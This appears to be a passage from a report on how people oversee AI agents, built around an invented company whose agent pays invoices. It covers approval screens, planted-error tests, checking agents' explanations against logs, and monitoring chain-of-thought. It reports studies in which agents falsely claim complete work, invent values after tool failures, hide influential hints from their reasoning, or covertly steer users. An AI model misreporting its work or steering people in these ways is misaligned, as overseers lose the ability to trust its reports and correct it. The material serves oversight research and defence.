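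In one example, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

The researchers compared four approval screens, each with 20 volunteers. The first and simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The table converts the published counts into the measures used here.

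| Screen | Detection rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Linked steps and effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

With more information, the volunteers became better at telling good requests from bad ones and more willing to reject requests. The greater willingness to reject would by itself have produced much of the increase in detection. If volunteers with the short description had kept their d′ of 1.26 but become as willing to reject as those with the linked steps, they would have rejected about 67% of the bad requests, but also 21% of the good ones.

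Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing the exact command raised detection by about 12 percentage points, and adding the instruction and log raised it by another 11. The further gain from linking the steps is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with linked steps, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation arose from a dependency across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 both with and without the links. The study was small, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

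Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from following an agent. In an October 2026 trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts made four decisions with an agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options each time, picked by a coin flip. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This didn't test error detection, because neither option was wrong. But more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so a company can't learn how much its approvers defer to the agent by asking them.

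The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report on the trial, gives two reasons to find the result less worrying. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and analysts who worked with AI were faster and made fewer serious errors. Following an agent is often sensible, which is partly why its occasional errors are hard to catch.

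### Why people miss rare errors

People who review mostly good work for weeks come to expect it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, notes that people's prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence how they interpret what they see. For an approver who considers missed errors and false alarms equally bad, the best strategy can even be to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

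*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard theory to derive the best threshold from how common the signal is, how well the observer detects it and what each outcome is worth. In its simplest form, the approver should reject an invoice if the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong invoice as from a right one, where

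β = [(1 − P) / P] × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error)

and P is the share of wrong invoices. Consider an approver with a d′ of 2.1 who regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If 20% of the invoices are wrong, β is 4 and the best threshold catches 65% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, β is 49 and the approver should catch only 21%. At 0.5%, the figure is 7%. Eyesight, skill and effort are the same in all three cases.

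The costs can offset this. If a missed error costs twenty times as much as a false rejection, the same approver should catch about 73% of the errors when 2% of the invoices are wrong. But approvers may not feel that cost. If suppliers complain about every delay, while a wrong payment comes to light months later in another department, approvers will naturally lean towards approving. A manager can partly change this by telling them what a missed error costs and not rushing them.

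This is theory, and real approvers also get bored and tired, which lowers d′ itself. The volunteers who saw only a short description stopped 45% of the bad requests when half of their requests were bad. Anthropic's testers, who had one bad prompt in a whole session, stopped 13.6% of the bad prompts. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the tasks, people and screens also differed.

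### Running a planted-error test

A planted error is an action that a company knows is wrong and puts into an approver's queue to see whether the approver stops it. Waiting for natural errors takes too long where errors are rare, and the company learns of most of them only if somebody catches them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary sample of 100 items with two defects, where missing one defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

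The planted errors should resemble those the agent makes. The invented company could take old invoices and reproduce past mistakes in them, such as the caterer in place of the cleaner, a second copy of a paid invoice with a new number, or a bank account that differs in two digits. If all the planted errors are crude, the test will overstate how well the approver catches real ones. Missing an error that leaves no sign on the screen or in the available documents shows only that the approver lacked the evidence to catch it.

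The planted invoices must also be unambiguously wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two experienced people should therefore judge each planted case independently, and the company should drop any case they disagree on. The company also needs invoices known to be correct so that it can calculate the false rejection rate.

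Approving a planted invoice must never trigger a real payment. The safest method is to have the payment system block every invoice on a list that neither the agent nor the approver can see, and the company should check that the block works before the test begins. The software should reveal the planted error as soon as the approver has decided, because a conscientious approver may otherwise call the real supplier about a fraud that never happened. The company then has to remove the case from its books and from the data it uses to evaluate or train the agent.

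Planting too many errors changes the job that the test is meant to measure. If 5 payments in a queue of 1,000 large payments are wrong, adding 50 planted errors raises the share of wrong payments from 0.5% to 5.2%, and approvers will notice. Planting a handful a month, at irregular times and at different points in the working day, is closer to normal conditions. A test at nine in the morning would miss the kind of fall that Anthropic found.

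When a business plants errors rarely, it needs more time to measure precisely how often approvers catch them. If approvers catch 18 of 20, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 68% to 99% by the exact binomial method. The interval narrows to about 82% to 95% if they catch 90 of 100, and to about 87% to 93% if they catch 360 of 400.

Whether 100 cases are enough depends on the decision. To reach a reliability of 97.5%, the invented company needs a detection rate of at least 87.5%. The interval runs from 82% to 95%, so the true rate could be above or below that threshold. The company would have to collect more cases or accept that its approver may fall slightly short. If it only wanted to know whether review catches more than half of the errors, 100 cases would be plenty.

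Approvers should know that there are planted errors, but not which cases contain them. They should also agree to the test and know how the results will be used. Knowing about the test probably makes them somewhat more watchful, so the measured detection rate may be a little too high. A secret test might give a more accurate rate the first time, but approvers would then have good reason to distrust both the queue and the manager.

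In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that an approver who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. Small samples are another reason not to judge individual approvers on this data. If five approvers share the 100 planted errors, each sees 20, and a person who catches 15 may be no worse at spotting errors than a colleague who catches 18.

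### The invoice example with weak review

If the invented company's approver had the same detection rate as Anthropic's testers, the approver would correct about 54 of the 400 wrong invoices in the queue. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether a rate from programming applies to invoices.

| Detection rate | Wrong payments | Invoices right | Review cost per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
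| No review | 600 | 94.0% | – |
| 13.6% | 546 | 94.5% | $184 |
| 90% | 240 | 97.6% | $28 |

The company would still pay $10,000 a month for 2,000 reviews, and each invoice would have an approver's name beside it. If each wrong payment costs $100, review pays for itself only if the approver corrects at least 100 invoices a month, a detection rate of 25%. The company can't tell from the approval record alone whether the approver meets that rate.

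Weak review also changes how many invoices the company should send to the approver. The comparison of thresholds assumed that the approver catches 90% of errors however long the queue is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so each routine request uses up attention that a dangerous one will need. If the company raises its reviews from 2,000 to 5,000 a month, 520 of the wrong invoices reach the approver instead of 400. But if the detection rate falls below about 69% because the queue is longer, more wrong payments get through than before, even though the company has spent another $15,000 on reviews.

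### Remedies

The most promising tested change is to show approvers the information they need to decide. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing the exact command, the original instruction and the history together raised detection from 45% to 67.5%, though decisions took more than twice as long. Many agents show far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. People tend to switch prompts off when they face hundreds of uninformative ones.

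Asking approvers less often is therefore also a remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as impossible for people to approve each action in long chains of work. It lists matching review to risk, as AWS's tiers do, and batch review, in which a person examines related actions together. At the invented company, an approver might see all of one supplier's invoices side by side. This would plausibly make duplicates and changed bank details easier to spot, but the company would have to test that by planting errors of both kinds.

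Other remedies deal with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. One is to have approvers record their own answer before they see the agent's. For example, the approver chooses a supplier from the invoice alone, and the software then shows whether the agent chose the same one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports the broader idea of combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice.

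The trial with the 50 analysts suggests a limit to this method. According to The Insider, analysts who had already stated a view changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. A company that uses the method should therefore store the first answer and send disagreements to a second person, rather than just letting the approver reconsider. Doing the work twice is also expensive, so the method suits large payments better than routine ones.

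Changing the form of the advice may also help. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that an AI recommendation changed how much evidence people required, while hypothesis-driven support left that amount about the same as without AI. Training and confidence scores have a less consistent record, according to the review *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which also cites cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. A company shouldn't assume a training course has worked unless the detection rate rises without a similar rise in false rejections.

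### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents not only causes approval fatigue but also gradually destroys the abilities that oversight requires. Because the agent does the work, the person practises it less and loses their sense of what a normal case looks like. The agent also produces more steps than anyone can follow, and most of them are fine, so the person learns to rely on shortcuts such as trusting fluent text. This leaves the overseer poorly prepared when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

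They add that the damage may also affect the agents, because developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals can produce more of them, which makes careful review even harder.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that reward quick approval. They also want the work to be approved by someone other than the person who benefits from it.

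They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that tools are necessary, but say that tools can't remove fatigue from long sessions or make up for lost expertise. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current rules require oversight anyway.

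The argument about fatigue is stronger than the one about lost skill. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, with the reservations already given, and so are the approval figures. The evidence for long-term loss of skill comes largely from research into other kinds of automation, self-reports by programmers, and early studies of people who write with chatbots. None of this shows how quickly an accounts clerk who approves an agent's invoices would lose the ability to spot a bad one, or whether a few hours of ordinary bookkeeping each month would prevent that.

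A company with enough approvers could test whether processing some invoices without the agent every week affects how well they catch errors. It would choose half of them at random to do this, give both halves the same kinds of planted errors, and compare their detection and false rejection rates after six months and again after a year.

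## Checking that an explanation matches what the agent did

The invented company's agent attaches a note to every payment, and a busy approver may read the note instead of the execution log. The note can be wrong even when the payment is right, as in the Northgate case, where the note wrongly mentioned a match by tax number.

### Summaries, reasons and inner computation

An agent's explanation can be a summary of its actions, a reason for its decision, or an account of the computation inside the AI model. The execution log alone is enough to check the summary, but not the other two.

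A summary describes events, such as "opened the purchase order, then paid $7,400". If the log is complete, a person or a program can look up each event in it.

When an agent gives a reason for an action, it also claims that the reason caused the action. If the agent writes that it paid an invoice because the purchase order matched, a log showing that it never opened the order would disprove this. But the log can't confirm the reason. The agent may have opened the order and then paid because the supplier had called the invoice urgent in an email. To find out why it paid, the company has to change the inputs and run the case again.

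An account of inner computation is about a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between its input and its output. Ordinary logs don't contain them, and companies that use a model through a provider's service generally can't see them. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, worked with three open models, whose activations anyone can record. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the activations whether an agent would falsely report success. On average, its F1 score was 0.059 higher than the best AI grader's. But a probe gives only a risk estimate, so the approver can't learn from it why the agent chose one Northgate over the other.

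Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is text that the model generates, not a direct view of its computation, so it needs the same tests as any other stated reason. A company may also see only the provider's summary of the reasoning instead of the original text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, note that summarising can remove the signs of doubt and changes of mind that a checker would need.

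### Scoring a summary claim by claim

To score a summary, the company needs one list made from the log and another made from the explanation:

1. Before reading the explanation, someone goes through the log and lists the material facts, meaning those an approver or auditor would need to know.
2. A person or an AI model splits the explanation into claims, each small enough for a log entry to confirm or refute.
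3. A checker looks up each claim in the log, including what the agent's tools returned. A supplier search that found nothing doesn't support the claim "supplier confirmed".
4. The checker marks which material facts the explanation states correctly.

The two scores are

precision = claims the log supports / all claims

recall = material facts stated correctly / all material facts

Suppose Northgate Cleaning sends an invoice for $7,400. Company policy requires a three-way match, but there is no delivery record, and the agent pays anyway.

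| Explanation | Execution log | Claim supported? | Material fact stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier is Northgate Cleaning | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Amount is $7,400 | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Purchase order has the same amount | Same | Yes | Yes |
| No earlier payment of this invoice | Search found none | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded under cleaning costs | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice arrived as a PDF | Same | Yes | Not material |
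| Paid on 10 March | Paid on 12 March | No | No |
| Supplier matched by tax number | Matched by name | No | No |
| – | A second supplier has a similar name | – | No |
| – | No delivery record, so the payment broke policy | – | No |
| – | Confidence score just above the threshold | – | No |

The log supports six of the eight claims, so precision is 75%. The explanation includes five of the ten material facts, so recall is 50%. If the agent added twelve more claims as true and trivial as the one about the PDF, precision would rise to 90% (18 of 20), but the approver would be no better informed.

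The wrong payment date is a minor error that the company can correct from its bank statement. The missing delivery record is far more serious, because the company may have paid for cleaning it never received. Yet fixing the date would improve the unweighted scores more. Either change would raise recall to 60%, but fixing the date would raise precision to 87.5%, while disclosing the missing record would raise it only to 78%.

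The company can correct this by weighting the facts:

weighted recall = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of fact i, and mᵢ is 1 if the explanation states that fact correctly and 0 if it doesn't. One option is a weight of 10 for anything that should have stopped the payment, 3 for anything that should have prompted a further check, and 1 for the rest. The missing delivery record gets 10, the match by name and the second supplier get 3 each, and the other seven facts get 1 each, for a total of 23. The explanation scores 5 of the 23, or 22%. Correcting the date alone would raise this to 26%, and disclosing the missing record alone would raise it to 65%.

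These weights are a matter of judgement, so finance and audit staff should agree on them before anyone scores an explanation. A simpler rule is to fail every explanation that omits a policy exception, whatever its other scores.

Precision and recall can both be 100% even when the payment is wrong, for example if the agent pays Northgate Catering for the cleaning and its note describes exactly that. The scores also don't measure whether approvers understand the note.

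Programs can do part of the checking. In *QUACK* (2026), a test of agents that play a game with hidden roles, software extracts claims from the agents' statements, and fixed rules compare each claim with the game's event log. A person who checked 200 of the claims found that 199 had been both extracted and judged correctly. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check for tool calls, in which separate software intercepts the calls, compares them with those the agent reports, and sorts the mismatches into invented calls, hidden calls, wrong tools and wrong inputs. A person or an AI grader still has to check vaguer claims, such as "this is a well-established supplier".

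### How often agents' reports match their logs

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared final reports with logs in 1,140 runs. Twelve AI models reviewed sets of files, for example for security problems in a billing service, and had to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The table shows what the agents reported in those runs.

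| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

A test of precision alone would make Grok-4.6 look by far the most reliable of the four, because it rarely made a false claim about what it had read. It usually left out the files it hadn't read, which only a test of recall reveals.

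The false claims often concealed real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. These rates don't apply to invoices, because Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and complicated after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus on them. They also used an AI grader to decide what each report claimed.

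Agents' reports seem to be much more accurate when agents can easily check their own results. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formal mathematics, 2,959 of 2,969 reports on whether a problem was solved matched the result from an independent checking program. All ten errors were false claims of success, so the error rate for unsolved problems alone must be higher than the overall 0.3%.

Whether an agent reports a failure honestly can also depend on what its tools return. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances in fictional company systems where every lookup failed. The model always reported the failure when the tool returned an error. But when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, the model presented an unusable or invented value as real, or gave a false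 excuse, in 45.3% of cases.

The rate across all types of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when the researchers required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The invented company could add the same instruction and have its supplier database return an error instead of an empty field.

### Testing a stated reason

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it states what led to the action. The usual test is to change an input and see whether the decision and the stated reason change together.

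Suppose the agent writes that it paid an invoice because the purchase order matched. To test this, the company halves the amount on the purchase order and reruns the case in a copy of the system that can't move money. If the agent now withholds payment and cites the mismatch, its original explanation passes the test. If it pays and still cites a matching order, the new explanation is false, and the match probably didn't determine the original decision either. If it pays but gives another reason, such as years of business with the supplier, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have had two sufficient reasons originally.

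The company can also change something the explanation doesn't mention. For example, it might add a line to the supplier's email saying that a director has already approved the payment. If the agent then pays invoices it would otherwise have held, but its notes don't mention the line, the notes omit something that affected the decision. Because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the company should run it many times with and without the line and compare how often it pays. These tests check the explanation only against the inputs that the company changes.

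Anthropic used the second design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are now several generations old.

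Young repeated the test with twelve open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Then

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The rate was 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Some of the switches may have been due to chance, since there was only one run without a hint for comparison.

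How often models acknowledged influential hints varied widely by type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor and 35.5% of those attributed to the model's own earlier answer. This is a concern for companies because business emails often appeal to seniority and to supposed earlier agreements.

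The rate also depends heavily on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young mainly used an AI model to grade whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and used a panel of AI models only where it found none. On the same answers, the second method gave a rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the main grader. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Faithfulness rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

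An approver usually sees the agent's answer but not its reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A company should therefore run its tests on the text its approvers see.

### Monitoring written reasoning

A monitor may find enough clues in an unfaithful chain of thought to notice a problem, while a faithful chain of thought may be too difficult for it to judge. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately from monitorability, their term for a given monitor's ability to detect a given problem.

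In one experiment, a DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. When researchers removed a pattern in its activations that went with reasoning about a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection to the answer. Three AI models then judged the analyses as a jury. Although the jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, its judgments were right only 42% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

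In another experiment, a monitor that read an AI's reasoning correctly picked out the answers that a hint had changed. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. A company that pays for a monitor to read its agent's reasoning should compare it with a rule that looks only at the agent's final answer.

Newer models don't necessarily make this easier. OpenAI acknowledges in its September 2026 *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

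### Explaining a whole run

Agents' logs can run to hundreds of pages, so companies will often want software to write the explanation afterwards. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that does this. It first splits the user's goal into small requirements. At each step of the run, it records whether the agent acted as though a requirement was settled and whether the log contained evidence for that. In the case of the invoice with no delivery record, the agent acted as though the cleaners had done the work, but the log held no evidence of it, so the system would flag this as "ungrounded". An AI model turns the resulting report into prose only after these checks.

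Human annotators built reference reports of the same kind by hand from 32 logs of agents answering research questions. The system's reports reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6.1% when the same AI model wrote the whole report from a single prompt. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because the scoring counted any discrepancy in an entry as an error and the researchers had designed the report format themselves. The prose explanations are easier to compare. Human raters judged 46% of the explanations the model wrote directly from the log to be unfaithful, and none of those written from the system's reports.

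### Tracing a failure to one step

After a wrong payment, the company wants to know where the run went wrong and, if several agents worked on it, which one was responsible. Suppose one agent reads an invoice and records $7,400 as $74,000, a second checks the data and misses the error, and a third sends the money.

Researchers disagree about which step to blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) picks the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is the misreading. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable, which makes the checking agent responsible because its job was to catch such errors. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents and steps in one failure, which would include both the misreading and the checking agent.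 A company should choose its definition before it measures accuracy, because the same answer can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

An early benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), showed an AI model the log of a failed task all at once, step by step, or in halves, which the model narrowed down to a single step. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark's logs contained only what the agents had written, not the instructions and messages they had received. In at least 21% of its 184 failures, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log.

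Chen and colleagues therefore recorded the inputs too for 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Experts independently labelled the component and step responsible for each failure, then settled uncertain cases together. Their initial agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

| What the AI model had | Right component | Right step |
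|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

In these tests, the AI model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full log fell to 59% for the component and 26% for the step. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. At these rates, a company can use the AI's answer as a place to start looking, but it shouldn't change an agent's instructions or blame an employee based on that alone.

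### Checking AI graders against experts

Nobody can compare thousands of explanations with the agents' logs by hand, so companies will probably use AI graders for most of this work. Vineis and colleagues compared their grader's results with human ratings. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people had judged unfaithful, but only 9 of the 25 they had judged incomplete. This makes sense because the grader can check each claim in an explanation against the log, but the explanation doesn't show which facts are missing. Giving the grader the list of material facts should help, though a company would have to test that too.

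A grader can agree with experts on most requirements and still miss the ones the agent failed to meet. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tests graders against 2,586 human judgements on 100 agent runs. The agent had met about 70% of the requirements, so a grader that passed everything would be right about 70% of the time. For this reason, the study scores graders mainly on how well they find the unmet requirements.

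Published checks of individual claims are rare. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in research papers written by AI agents, found no earlier study that compared the verdicts from such checks, claim by claim, with labels from people who hadn't seen the verdicts.

A company can run this kind of check on a small scale. Suppose its grader has marked 900 claims as supported and 100 as unsupported. Experts who don't know the verdicts check all 100 claims marked unsupported and a random 100 of those marked supported. They find that 80 of the claims marked unsupported are in fact unsupported, but so are 4 of those marked supported. The experts and the grader therefore agree on 176 of 200 claims, or 88%. But 4% of 900 is 36, so the grader has probably missed about 36 unsupported claims. That would bring the total to about 116, of which the grader found 80, or only about 69%.

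At least two experts should label the same claims, because their agreement shows how much agreement to expect from a grader. In Li, Ma and colleagues' security study, two human experts agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.56), but the AI jury agreed with either of them much less (about 0.15), so it couldn't replace them.

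## Checking that explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can match the execution log in every detail and still be useless to its reader. An approver has perhaps a minute to decide on one payment, while a board has to decide whether the agent should make payments at all. The company therefore has to test each explanation on its intended readers by measuring whether they make better decisions with it than without it.

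### What each reader has to decide

| Reader | Decision or question | What they need to know | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Should this payment go ahead? | The exact payment, the weakest point in the case for it, and evidence they can check on the spot | Wrong payments stopped and right payments held up, with and without the explanation |
| Process owner (the manager responsible for how the company pays invoices) | Should the agent's instructions, tools or threshold change? | What makes the agent act as it does, and where it goes wrong | Correct predictions of the agent's next decision, and time to find the cause of an error |
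| Internal auditor | Did the controls work, and do the records prove it? | Each step, who or what took it, and the document behind it | Share of known causes found, time taken, and agreement between two auditors |
| Affected customer, supplier or employee | Is this decision wrong, and how can I get it changed? | The facts and the rule behind the decision, and who can reverse it | Share of wrong decisions they get reversed, and share of right ones they contest |
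| Board | How much risk from the agent should the company accept? | Losses, how often they occur, how uncertain the figures are, and the options | Whether members can state the cost and the likely benefit of each option |

To test whether explanations help process owners and auditors, a company needs past failures whose causes it already knows. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 20 people who had used programming agents. Participants answered questions about ten logs, shown either as the agent's plain output or in a visual format. The researchers measured accuracy and response time and concluded that the visual format improved both. A company should also record both, since answering faster doesn't help an auditor who names the wrong cause.

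### One wrong payment, explained twice

Suppose Northgate Cleaning sends an invoice for $4,800 without a tax number. The agent picks Northgate Catering, the approver accepts, and the company pays the wrong firm. Before the payment, the approver should have seen something like this:

> Pay $4,800 to Northgate Catering? The invoice has no tax number, so the agent matched the supplier by name alone, and Northgate Cleaning also fits that name. The bank account on the invoice ends in 4471, but Northgate Catering's account on file ends in 9026. The bank can't recall this payment once it is sent.

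A board would normally hear about a single payment only as an example of a wider problem:

> In March the company paid $4,800 to the wrong supplier and got it back three weeks later. The invoice had no tax number, so the agent had matched the supplier by name alone. About 300 invoices a month have no tax number. In a random sample of 200 of these, 9 were paid to the wrong supplier (4.5%, 95% interval 2.4% to 8.3%). Phoning the supplier about each one would cost about $1,500 a month and save about $1,350, though the saving could be from $700 to $2,500. Should we add this check?

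The approver needs to know the exact payment, where the match is weak, which other supplier fits, what evidence settles the question, and whether the bank can recall the money. The board needs to know the loss, its cause, how common the error is, how uncertain that estimate is, and what the proposed remedy costs and saves.

| | Approver's note | Board's note |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the approver needs | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
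| Facts the board needs | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The only fact that both notes give both readers is that the agent relied on the name. These scores measure only what the notes contain, so the company still has to find out how people use them. It can give some approvers the invoice with the new note and others the same invoice with the agent's usual note, then count how many in each group stop the payment. It can separately ask board members whether the phone calls would pay for themselves. The correct answer is that nobody can tell yet, so a member who is sure either way has misread the figures.

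### Explanations that make people agree

A plausible reason for a payment can persuade an approver to accept it even when the payment is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI system suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half the time. Its answer came alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

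The first two columns of figures below are from the experiment. The last two apply its rates to the invented company's queue of 2,000 invoices, 400 of them wrong, assuming that each wrong payment accepted costs $100 and each right one rejected costs $5.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions in the queue | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 78.2% | 32.8% | 58% | $33,900 |
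| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 66% | $34,900 |
| With sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 65% | $29,400 |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% | 69% | $32,400 |

Adding an explanation would raise the share of correct decisions by eight percentage points but cost the company about $1,000 more, because approvers would let more wrong payments through. A company that looked only at accuracy would adopt the explanation, and would prefer explanations with sources to sources alone, even though sources alone would cost $3,000 less. The calculation is only an illustration, since the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong without help, and an accounts clerk should do far better on invoices.

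*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found a similar pattern in an experiment with more than 1,500 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, so the net effect was close to zero.

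The book reviews were an exception, since explanations raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence, even when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could already see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

### When explanations reduce wrong acceptances

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall.

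In the largest mazes, the highlighted route clearly reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The estimated difference was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no difference (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). In the small and medium mazes, there was no clear difference. When the researchers wrote out the same route as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

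Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. People weigh this effort against the benefit, and many accept the AI's answer if checking is nearly as hard as doing the task themselves. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

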